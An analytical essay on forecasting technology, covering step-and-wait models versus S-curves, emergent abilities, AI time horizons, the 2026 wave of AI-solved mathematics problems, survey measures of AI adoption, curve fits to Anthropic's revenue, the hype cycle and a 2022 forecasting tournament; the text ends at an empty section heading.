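The model has two parts. One predicts how large the next improvement will be, and the other predicts how long it will take to arrive. Each technology has its own typical step and its own typical wait, but a young technology has too short a record to show what they are. The model therefore borrows from the others. Leaving aside outside factors such as the number of competitors, its prediction simplifies to

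next step = w × (this technology's average step) + (1 − w) × (general average step)

with w = Mn / (Mn + α − 1)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken so far, and M and α are numbers estimated from all the technologies together. Suppose that M is 2 and α is 5. A brand-new technology has n = 0, so w is zero and the forecast is the general average. After two steps w is 0.5, and after eight it is 0.8, so the technology's own history counts for most of the forecast. The wait has a formula of the same form. By alternating predicted waits and predicted steps, the forecaster can extend the staircase as far into the future as they like.

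The size and frequency of the jumps varied widely between technologies. Incandescent lamps typically improved by about 12 percent after a wait of nearly 20 years, while magnetic storage improved by about 42 percent every 15 months. Even magnetic storage took 28 months to double, compared with the 13 months predicted by Kryder's law, the rule of thumb for hard drives.

To test the model, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of each technology's record and predicted them from the rest. The table gives the median error when the models used only past performance. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means being off by about 22 percent.

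| Model | Shape of the forecast | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 |
| No change | Flat line | 0.24 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 |
| Gompertz | S-curve, with an early inflection point | 0.31 |
| Exponential | Constant growth rate | 0.45 |

Step And Wait did best. More surprisingly, a forecaster who assumed that nothing would improve (second row) did better over five years than one who fitted any of the S-curves, and much better than one who assumed exponential growth.

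Step And Wait's advantage is less certain. When the models could also use facts such as the year a technology appeared and how many rivals it had, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13 and the logistic curve's rose to 0.31. Yet both had a median error of 7 percent when measured as a percentage of performance. Step And Wait gave the best forecast, or tied for it, on only 10 of the 25 technologies. It missed the rise of LED lighting by a factor of about four, and the other models did little better.

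### Whether the staircase is real

A record of the best product so far is always a staircase, because it can't fall and it rises only when somebody sells something better. Suppose engineers in a laboratory improve a battery by 10 percent a year and their company launches a new version every three years. The sales catalogue will show a jump of 33 percent every three years and no change in between, although the underlying progress is steady.

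The data are open to this objection. Sood and colleagues recorded the best performance of any product on the market and counted every improvement, however small, as a step. They list their assumption that nothing improved between steps as a limitation.

If progress were steady between launches, a step after a four-year wait should be about twice as large as one after a two-year wait. In the fitted model, an extra year of waiting changed the expected size of the next step by at most 4 percent. That is hard to reconcile with hidden progress at a constant rate, so launch dates alone probably don't explain the steps.

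The forecasting contest is weaker evidence. The median technology in the study averaged about four and a half years between steps, so a five-year test often contained just one. In such a short test, a forecast of no change can do well even if the underlying trend is smooth. A 20-year contest would have been more informative, but few of the technologies had long enough records.

The same doubt applies to AI. METR's chart can rise only when a company releases a model, but training continues between releases. A flat stretch may therefore mean that progress has stopped or only that the next model isn't out yet. Unlike a battery maker's customers, outsiders now sometimes learn what unreleased models can do, because some of those models' mathematical results are being published.

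### New methods and new ceilings

Some steps are larger because engineers have changed their method. The airspeed record, which Astral Codex Ten uses as an example of successive S-curves, shows how such a change can raise the maximum speed.

A propeller loses efficiency as the tips of its blades approach the speed of sound and shock waves form on them. By 1939 propeller aircraft had reached about 755 kilometres an hour, and they improved little after that. A turbojet has no propeller, and instead compresses the incoming air, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft forward with the exhaust. Heat limits its speed, because the incoming air gets hotter as the aircraft flies faster, and the turbine blades can withstand only so much. A ramjet has no compressor or turbine. The aircraft's forward motion compresses the air, so a ramjet can't start from a standstill, but it works well at speeds where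 a turbojet performs poorly.

Astral Codex Ten describes the last generation of record-breaking aircraft as ramjets, which is loosely right. The Lockheed SR-71 set the current speed record of about 3,530 kilometres an hour in 1976. At high speed, its turbojets sent some of the air around the core and so behaved partly like ramjets.

Each of these limits came from a particular part of the engine. A design without that part avoided the limit but had a different one. This is why a new method changes the maximum performance, and why no one could have predicted how fast a jet would fly from even perfect data on propellers.

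In a made-up example, an old method has a ceiling of 100 and a new one has a ceiling of 1,000. Both follow exact logistic curves with the same initial growth rate, but the new one starts later.

| Year | Old method | New method | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 8 | 95 | 2 | 95 |
| 10 | 99 | 18 | 99 |
| 12 | 100 | 119 | 119 |
| 14 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 16 | 100 | 881 | 881 |

In year 10 a logistic curve fits the record perfectly and puts the ceiling at 100, which is correct for the old method. The new method has less than a fifth of the old one's performance, so it doesn't appear in the record. Two years later it overtakes the old method. A forecaster could have foreseen this only by tracking the new method while it was still behind.

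Sony had this problem with computer monitors. According to Sood and colleagues, LCD screens first overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again, and took a lasting lead in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes, and in 2006 it had to form a joint venture with Samsung to make LCDs.

A new method doesn't always bring an immediate jump. AI Impacts found only one jump in the airspeed record worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and it came in 1956, when jets had already held the record for about a decade. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat the previous record by about 310 miles an hour. Records had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, so the jump equaled 19 years of progress. Afterwards they rose by 129 miles an hour each year. The rise in the maximum temperature at which materials superconduct also sped up after a jump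 in 1987, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. In both cases the faster pace eventually mattered more than the jump.

A successor does not always arrive. The airspeed record has stood for half a century, though this partly depends on the rules. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at more than 7,000 kilometres an hour in 1967, but that flight doesn't count because another aircraft had carried the X-15 into the air.

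### Emergent abilities and reasoning models

AI researchers have also disagreed about which jumps are real. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent abilities" that smaller language models lacked, larger ones had, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tests, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

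Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring had created most of these jumps. A test that accepts only perfect answers makes steady improvement look sudden. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, both all or nothing.

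Schaeffer and colleagues had a good case that the underlying ability grew smoothly. But the jumps still mattered to anyone who needed the exact product of two numbers, because the model was useful to them only once it got every digit right. Unreliable multiplication is now mostly a problem of the past. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people mocked leading models for it only a few years ago.

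Reasoning models are a stronger candidate for a sudden gain in ability, because they came from a new training method. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model averaged 74 percent on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad team. GPT-4o, released four months earlier, had averaged 12 percent. An exam that marks only the final answer exaggerates the gain, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. But Epoch AI also found a one-off gain, followed by faster improvement, on scales with no fixed maximum.

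Ryan Greenblatt had found no further very large jumps in AI progress when he wrote Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* in August 2025. At the start of the year, he had thought that companies might progress very fast by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. Companies did expand it, and several also trained models much larger than GPT-4, but GPT-5, the newest model, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The horizons METR measured had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt thought the data also fitted a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3 in April, with more ordinary progress afterwards.

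His finding is compatible with Epoch AI's. The new method arrived in late 2024, and the trend after that can be steeper even if no single release stands out from it. The idea of a one-time bump has held up less well. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years, but by November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 110 days. If o3 had been a one-time bump, progress should have slowed to its earlier pace.

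### The mathematics results of 2026

The sharpest jump in AI so far came in mathematics. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the wave of AI solutions began in May, when OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture open since 1946. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's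 internal Claude models.

AI Impacts' yardstick gives a rough size for this wave. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* puts the half-life of notable conjectures at about 100 years, meaning that half remained unproved a century after they were proposed. At that rate, a list of 100 problems would take about 56 years to shrink to 68. Djbinder's comparison gives a jump of at least 33 years, since six months produced more results than the previous 34 years. Either way, the jump is moderate on AI Impacts' scale but huge for a field that had never had more than four such results in a year.

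The jump could be an artefact, because counts of solved problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. When AI tools began to help with the Erdős problems, much of their contribution was also finding old proofs in the literature. Publishing hundreds of results on one day also makes a rise look steeper.

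None of this accounts for the wave. Nobody had overlooked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a count over six months doesn't depend on what came out on a particular day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew only three of its 372 results within days and repaired 14 others. Counterexamples made up 21 percent of OpenAI's results, so easy ones don't account for most of the wave either. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, their share was a fifth for AI and a quarter for human mathematicians over the past decade.

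Distinguishing a sudden gain in ability from the crossing of a threshold is harder. The case for a threshold starts from the fact that the list of open problems contains only those that human mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. An AI system that improves steadily from the level of a schoolchild to just below that of the best mathematicians will solve none of them. A little more improvement then brings within reach many problems that have accumulated over centuries.

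AI's record in the years before the wave fits this account. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes systems that still struggled with school mathematics in mid-2024 and could solve problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the tipping point. During this time, the count of famous open problems solved by AI stayed at zero. Before the wave, Scientific American accurately described the models as useful research assistants that were nowhere near solving major open problems, but the remaining distance turned out to be short.

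OpenAI's success rate also suggests that the crossing was less abrupt than it appears from the number of papers. Leech and colleagues report that the company posed about 4,000 problems, so its model made progress on about 9 percent of them. It completely solved 63 percent of those 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. One would expect such partial results if problems vary gradually in difficulty and the model can now handle the easier ones.

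Adamczewski and Bloom ran a smaller, more controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, based on interest and difficulty, and gave each AI system 300 dollars per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems differed. But even at 3 percent, a company that tried 4,000 problems would have had about 120 results to publish. Much of the size of the October release therefore came from the number of problems OpenAI tried. Price mattered too. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a result typically costs 100 to 1,000 dollars, which makes it affordable to try thousands of problems.

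The case for a sudden gain in ability rests mainly on the hardest results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that he had regarded the October result on the zeta function as science fiction. Experts had expected anyone who could prove so much to prove the whole Riemann hypothesis at the same time. Yet the paper on the zeta result describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, also quoted in the collection, found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems. These proofs look more like a very able mathematician's use of known tools than a new kind of reasoning, though two examples can't settle this for all 372 problems.

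The wave of solved problems looks mostly like a threshold crossing. It happened while the underlying ability was growing fast, and companies made it steeper by trying thousands of problems. At METR's latest pace, measured mainly on software tasks, time horizons would become only about three times as long in half a year, while the yearly rate at which famous problems were solved rose at least sixteenfold. An additional jump in mathematical ability during 2026 is possible, but nobody can measure it directly because no single scale runs from school arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis.

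The threshold was in research, and practical usefulness may depend on crossing another one. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical consequences of the October results. One result speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, but by so little that he doesn't expect anyone to use it. He does expect people to find applications for some of the ideas once they understand them, as they have with mathematical ideas in the past.

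### Forecasting from a staircase

If progress comes in steps, a plateau may only be a wait for the next one, and how strongly it suggests a ceiling depends on how long such waits usually last. The 15 record-setting models in METR's data from February 2019 to November 2025 were about 5.8 months apart on average. If new records arrived at random at that average rate, about one wait in eight would last longer than a year. Fifteen months passed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a sceptic who concluded in early 2020 that progress had reached a ceiling would have been badly wrong. Records have come faster since, so a year without one would now be much stronger evidence of a ceiling.

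A steep rise may just as well be a one-time jump. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone would have led someone to predict that time horizons would double about every two months and pass 200 hours by November 2026, but METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours. A trend fitted to several years of models avoids this mistake, though it is slow to reflect a lasting change of pace.

The number of famous mathematics problems solved can't keep rising at its recent rate for long, because the 68 left of djbinder's hundred would run out in about 13 months. The rate will probably fall before then, since the problems solved first were likely the easier ones. A forecaster will see the same slowdown whether AI's mathematical ability has stalled or is still growing.

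## What AI use and revenue show about adoption

An S-curve should fit adoption better than capability, because the number of people and firms that could use AI is limited. But forecasters still have to decide what counts as using AI. Depending on the definition, American adoption in 2026 was either barely under way or approaching its halfway point.

### How many people and firms use AI

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI. From December 2025 to early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said they had, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

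These figures count each business equally, whether it is a bank or a corner shop. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on extra questions in the same survey, also weighted firms by number of employees. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

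Surveys of workers produce higher numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of workers who used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their jobs at about 41 percent in November 2025. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, get this figure by asking employed adults under 65, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who had used it for work in the previous week rose from roughly three in ten in late 2024 to nearly four in ten by the second quarter of 2026, according to a chart of their data by the writer Dror Poleg.

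That survey counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) breaks AI use down by occupation and task. More than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half. The drop is much steeper for individual tasks. More than 40 percent of tasks have at least a fifth of the people who do them using AI for the work, but fewer than 3 percent have at least half. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who did the underlying research, call this adoption widespread but shallow. They also found large differences in AI use between people who do very similar work.

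### How the definition changes the ceiling

| What the survey counts | Level | Date | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 | 100% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | 100% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | nearly 40% | second quarter of 2026 | 100% |
| Tasks for which at least half of workers use AI | under 3% | 2026 | 100% |
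| Spending on AI | rising fast | 2026 | no fixed maximum |

If every worker eventually uses AI weekly, the share who do can grow to only about two and a half times its current level, and its inflection point, at 50 percent, is close. The share of firms using AI could still grow more than fivefold. A count of people who have ever tried AI would level off sooner than either, because someone who used a chatbot once in 2023 and never went back is always counted.

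The real ceiling may also be below 100 percent, since some people's jobs may never give them a reason to use AI. Suppose that weekly use at work was 30 percent at the end of 2024 and 40 percent in mid-2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent can pass through both points, and so can one with a ceiling of 50 percent. The higher ceiling implies 47 percent by mid-2027 and the lower one implies 44 percent. A survey could easily miss that three-point difference, even though weekly use eventually approaches all workers on one curve and only half on the other.

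Spending differs from user counts because one user can spend far more than another. A programmer who moves from asking occasional questions to running several AI agents all day still counts as one user in every survey above, but the employer's bill may be many times larger.

Even a change in a survey's wording can look like a change in adoption. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* (November 2025) estimated from Census data that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". That same month, the Census Bureau broadened its question from whether firms used AI in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used AI only in accounting could truthfully answer no to the old question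 and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, the employment-weighted share was 32 percent.

Use almost certainly didn't triple within weeks, so anyone who joined the two series would have seen a false surge. The stall that The Economist described was misleading too. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI, measured by the old question, grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Among workers, growth was strongest in the quarter that ended in November, just as the magazine was writing about flimsy demand. Use at the largest firms may well have dipped, but only briefly and in that one part of the market.

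### A ceiling from three quarters of revenue

Anthropic's revenue looks like a better case for a curve fit, because accountants measure it in dollars and its growth recently slowed. The company published the figures in November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $11,555 million for the second quarter and $16,956 million for the third. First-half revenue was $16,286 million, which leaves $4,731 million for the first quarter. Revenue therefore grew about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third.

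A logistic curve has three unknowns, so it can pass exactly through three points. The reciprocal of revenue makes the calculation easy, because the logistic formula can be rewritten as

1/N = 1/K + (A/K)·e^(−rt)

The last term shrinks by the same proportion every quarter, so the steps by which 1/N approaches 1/K do too. With revenue in billions of dollars, 1/N was 0.2114, then 0.0865, then 0.0590. It fell by 0.1248 and then by 0.0276, which is 22 percent as much. If each later fall is 22 percent of the one before, the remaining falls add up to 0.0078. That puts 1/K at 0.0512 and the ceiling K at about $19.5 billion a quarter, only 15 percent above the latest figure.

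The result depends heavily on the last quarter. In the table, the first two quarters stay the same and only growth in the third changes.

| Growth in the third quarter | Fitted ceiling, per quarter |
|---|---|
| 40% | $18 billion |
| 47% (actual) | $19.5 billion |
| 60% | $23 billion |
| 80% | $32 billion |
| 100% | $49 billion |
| 144% | none |

A few large contracts signed in October instead of September could move the estimated ceiling by billions of dollars. The curve also fits the three quarters perfectly whatever caused the slowdown, so the fit is no evidence that revenue is following a logistic curve.

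The fitted curve, extended back to the third quarter of 2025, puts Anthropic's revenue at about $300 million, but actual revenue was $1,382 million. The estimate is too low because the curve needs very fast early growth to match the 144 percent growth of the second quarter. Growth over the two quarters before that averaged only 85 percent a quarter. Growth therefore sped up before it slowed down, which rules out a single logistic curve.

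The curve soon looked too low instead. It implies revenue of about $18.9 billion in the fourth quarter. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's "run rate" reached about $81 billion a year on 31 October, or $20.25 billion a quarter, which is above the curve's ceiling. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees. One strong month can inflate the result, and Anthropic cautions that the figure has not been independently verified and is not a forecast. Revenue for the whole fourth quarter will be a fairer test. But the run rate rose by about 14 percent in October, and three months at that pace would compound to 48 percent, almost exactly the growth of the third quarter.

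Even after slowing to 47 percent a quarter, growth is still very fast. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by 4.6. Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply, and growth this fast is hard to sustain at this scale. That is a good reason not to extrapolate 47 percent for years, but it doesn't show where revenue will level off.

### Why revenue might have slowed

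Some of Anthropic's other figures count against the explanation that a logistic ceiling suggests, which is that customers have bought nearly all the AI they want. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. If that figure covers all customers and the same quarters, spending by those customers accounts for roughly three quarters of current revenue. These are changes over a whole year, though, and demand could have weakened in the last few months without affecting them much.

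Anthropic may instead have been short of computing capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing that, by its own account, costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts, which a company with idle machines would not do. *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, notes that Anthropic had recently imposed usage limits that frustrated many customers, which also suggests a shortage. However, some of the short-term capacity may have gone into training new models, so the spending does not show how many customers Anthropic had to turn away.

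Prices also fell. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises growth from 47 to 52 percent and the fitted ceiling to about $21 billion. The price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown, and probably less than this adjustment suggests, because lower prices encourage people to use more.

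Customers may also have switched to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weak quarter on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, some objected to how the company retained data from its Fable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the competition, a curve fitted to Anthropic's revenue mixes changes in the company's market share with changes in the size of the market.

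Finally, the second quarter may have been the unusual one. Revenue grew 3.4-fold over the two quarters to March 2026 and 3.6-fold over the two quarters to September, so growth did not slow when measured in half-years. A large batch of customers signing up in the spring rather than the summer would produce this pattern.

All of these causes could have operated at once, and we can't tell from three revenue figures how much each contributed to the slowdown. But they lead to very different forecasts. If Anthropic lacked capacity, revenue should jump when new data centres open, whereas if customers already had all they wanted, the new data centres would stand partly empty. Information about prices, unused capacity and rivals' sales would help a forecaster far more than a better-fitting curve.

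### Why heavy use does not prove usefulness

Revenue is better evidence of value than a count of people who have tried a chatbot, because it shows that customers are willing to pay. But it is still imperfect evidence. Forrester describes AI use as partly subsidised, so some of it might disappear if customers had to pay the full cost. Firms also buy AI because they expect it to become useful, or because executives have told everyone to use it. And employees who use it heavily may produce more of something there was already enough of.

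Programming shows how this could happen. Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of code changes they propose doubles. Because proposed changes can be any size, the order gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Even if they don't, some of the extra code may work but be unnecessary.

Useful code also has to reach users. If AI raised the company's coding activity by 180 percent but its software releases by only 30 percent, customers would notice a modest improvement, and a measure of AI use in coding would greatly overstate it.

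Such a gap could arise if writing code was only part of the work behind each release. Say that coding took a share s of the time, AI made it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved, took as long as before. The number of releases would then be multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 if s is about 36 percent. On those assumptions, even AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56 percent, because the other 64 percent of the work would remain.

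More coding activity does not necessarily mean faster coding, and some of the extra code may go into useful internal tools or repairs that never appear as a release. The amount of AI-written code and the number of releases are therefore both poor guides to how much AI has achieved.

### Whether institutions set the pace

A company that can write code faster than it can test and approve it is a small example of how AI adoption can lag behind capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. They argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

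By November 2026 they were giving more weight to how much change AI could bring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capability. They place themselves on a chart with one axis for taking AI's potential seriously and another for taking the obstacles to its use seriously. They think many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and imagine that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so patients will benefit sooner only if someone also redesigns the trials. They regard existing institutions as a valuable source of stability, but think these institutions need serious reform.

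The adoption figures support much of this. Bick and colleagues found that people with the same job and access to similar tools differ in how much they use AI, which we would not expect if capability set the pace. Around the start of 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, and based on firms' own expectations, that share would rise to 22 percent in six months. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of software tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that period. The other four fifths of firms are probably not waiting for AI to handle longer tasks.

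Workers, however, do not always wait for their employers to adopt AI, so slow institutions delay official adoption more than they delay use. About 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, but firms that reported using AI employed only 32 percent of workers. The surveys differ in their questions and coverage, so the gap may not be real, but it is what we would expect if many employees had started using AI before their companies had any policy on it.

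A more serious reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the organisational work itself, rather than being only a tool that organisations must learn to use. In the example above, AI sped up only the coding. If it also halved the time for testing, planning and approval, releases would rise by about 120 percent instead of 30. New companies could also build their procedures around AI from the start and take business from older ones that adapt slowly. On this view the obstacles are real, but their size depends on how capable AI is, and how people used the models of 2025 may be a poor guide to how they would use much better ones.

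The reply is strongest for AI research, where the technology's developers are also its first users. An AI company does not need a hospital's approval or a regulator's trial to let its models run experiments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In its November filing, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If that happens, capability could grow very quickly while most firms are still deciding whether to adopt AI.

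Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their new research organisation will study the prospects of self-improving AI, among other subjects. But fast research inside a laboratory does not remove the obstacles outside it. Even AI companies need chips, electricity and buildings, and Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over the next two decades, mostly to obtain them. For most of the economy, the evidence so far favours the view that organisations set the pace of adoption, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do much of their planning, testing and reviewing.

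## Whether excitement and forecasts tracked what happened

When a technology attracts a lot of money and attention, an enthusiast may conclude that well-informed people expect something big, while a sceptic sees a bubble. To judge who is right, we need to know what happened to earlier technologies that caused similar excitement.

### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew the first hype cycle in 1995, and the firm soon turned it into an annual report. The curve shows expectations over time, in five phases:

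1. Technology trigger. A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. The press reports early successes, and some companies try the technology.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Trials disappoint and some suppliers fail. Investment continues only if the surviving ones improve their products.
4. Slope of enlightenment. People learn what the technology is good for, and more companies pay for trials.
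5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream use takes off.

Most technologies do not go from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption, so a slump in enthusiasm for AI would not necessarily be a stage on the way to success. In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that only about a fifth followed this path. Many came into wide use without a slump. Of those that had a slump, six in ten never recovered. If both estimates describe the same technologies, about half of them had a slump, because the fifth that recovered make up four tenths of that group.

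The investor Michael Mullany reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from Gartner's charts since 2000. He found that few technologies moved along the curve in a recognisable way, and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones early in their spread. Even a clear rise, fall and recovery in expectations may reveal little about the technology. Tomoya Akiyama and colleagues argued in 2026 that social influence alone can produce that pattern, however mature the technology is.

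### Forgotten failures

Excitement is evidence of success only if successful technologies cause it more often than failures do. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new technologies eventually succeed, and that 18 of those successes and 40 of the 80 failures caused excitement early on. Of the 58 exciting technologies, 18 succeeded, or 31 percent. Of the other 42, only two did, or 5 percent. Excitement is useful evidence in this case, although most exciting technologies still fail. If 72 of the 80 failures had caused excitement, the success rate would be 20 percent with or without it, so excitement would not help predict success.

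Someone who studies only the 20 successes will find that 90 percent of them caused early excitement in both cases, and so can't tell the two cases apart. This mistake, called survivorship bias, also makes the S-curve look more universal than it is. Researchers can fit a complete curve to hybrid corn because farmers took it up everywhere, but nobody uses the 33 Picturephones in Pittsburgh to teach diffusion theory. The average coefficients in Bass's sales model have the same flaw because they come largely from products that sold well enough to study, so a forecaster who applies them to a new product assumes that it will succeed.

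The bias can mislead people about sceptics too. Enthusiasts like to quote experts who scoffed at aeroplanes, but hardly anyone collects quotes from experts who were right to scoff at other inventions.

### Two earlier AI booms

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program knew 250 words and six rules of grammar. Its makers suggested that machine translation could be solved within three to five years. In 1966, a committee advising the American government found that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at about twice the cost, and most of the funding ended. Good automatic translation took about another half century and came from programs that learned from huge collections of translated text, which the researchers of 1954 had no way to build.

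The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Engineers wrote the rules after interviewing the specialist. One of the best known, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company tens of millions of dollars. Other firms set up AI departments and bought special computers to run expert systems. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build machines that could converse, translate and reason.

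Expert systems worked in narrow fields with stable rules. But specialists often couldn't put what they knew into words, every new product meant more rules to write and check, and the programs failed on cases that nobody had foreseen. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary ones had become cheaper and just as fast. The Japanese project ended without reaching its most ambitious goals.

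The demonstrations in both booms were genuine, and so were XCON's savings. The mistake was to expect the same method to work on much broader problems. Trying the 1954 translation program on a Russian newspaper would have shown its limits immediately. People couldn't have judged those limits from the amount of excitement about the program.

### The 2022 tournament

Some people have put numbers and dates on their expectations for AI, so those expectations can be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gathered forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

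A group of experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. The experts' forecast scores (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' scores 0.95, which is close to the worst possible score of 1.

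Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so one bad score proves little. But both groups also underestimated AI progress on three other benchmarks. Across all four, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent.

Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The superforecasters were more cautious than the experts about both AI and the climate technologies, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate.

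### Experts, superforecasters and the public

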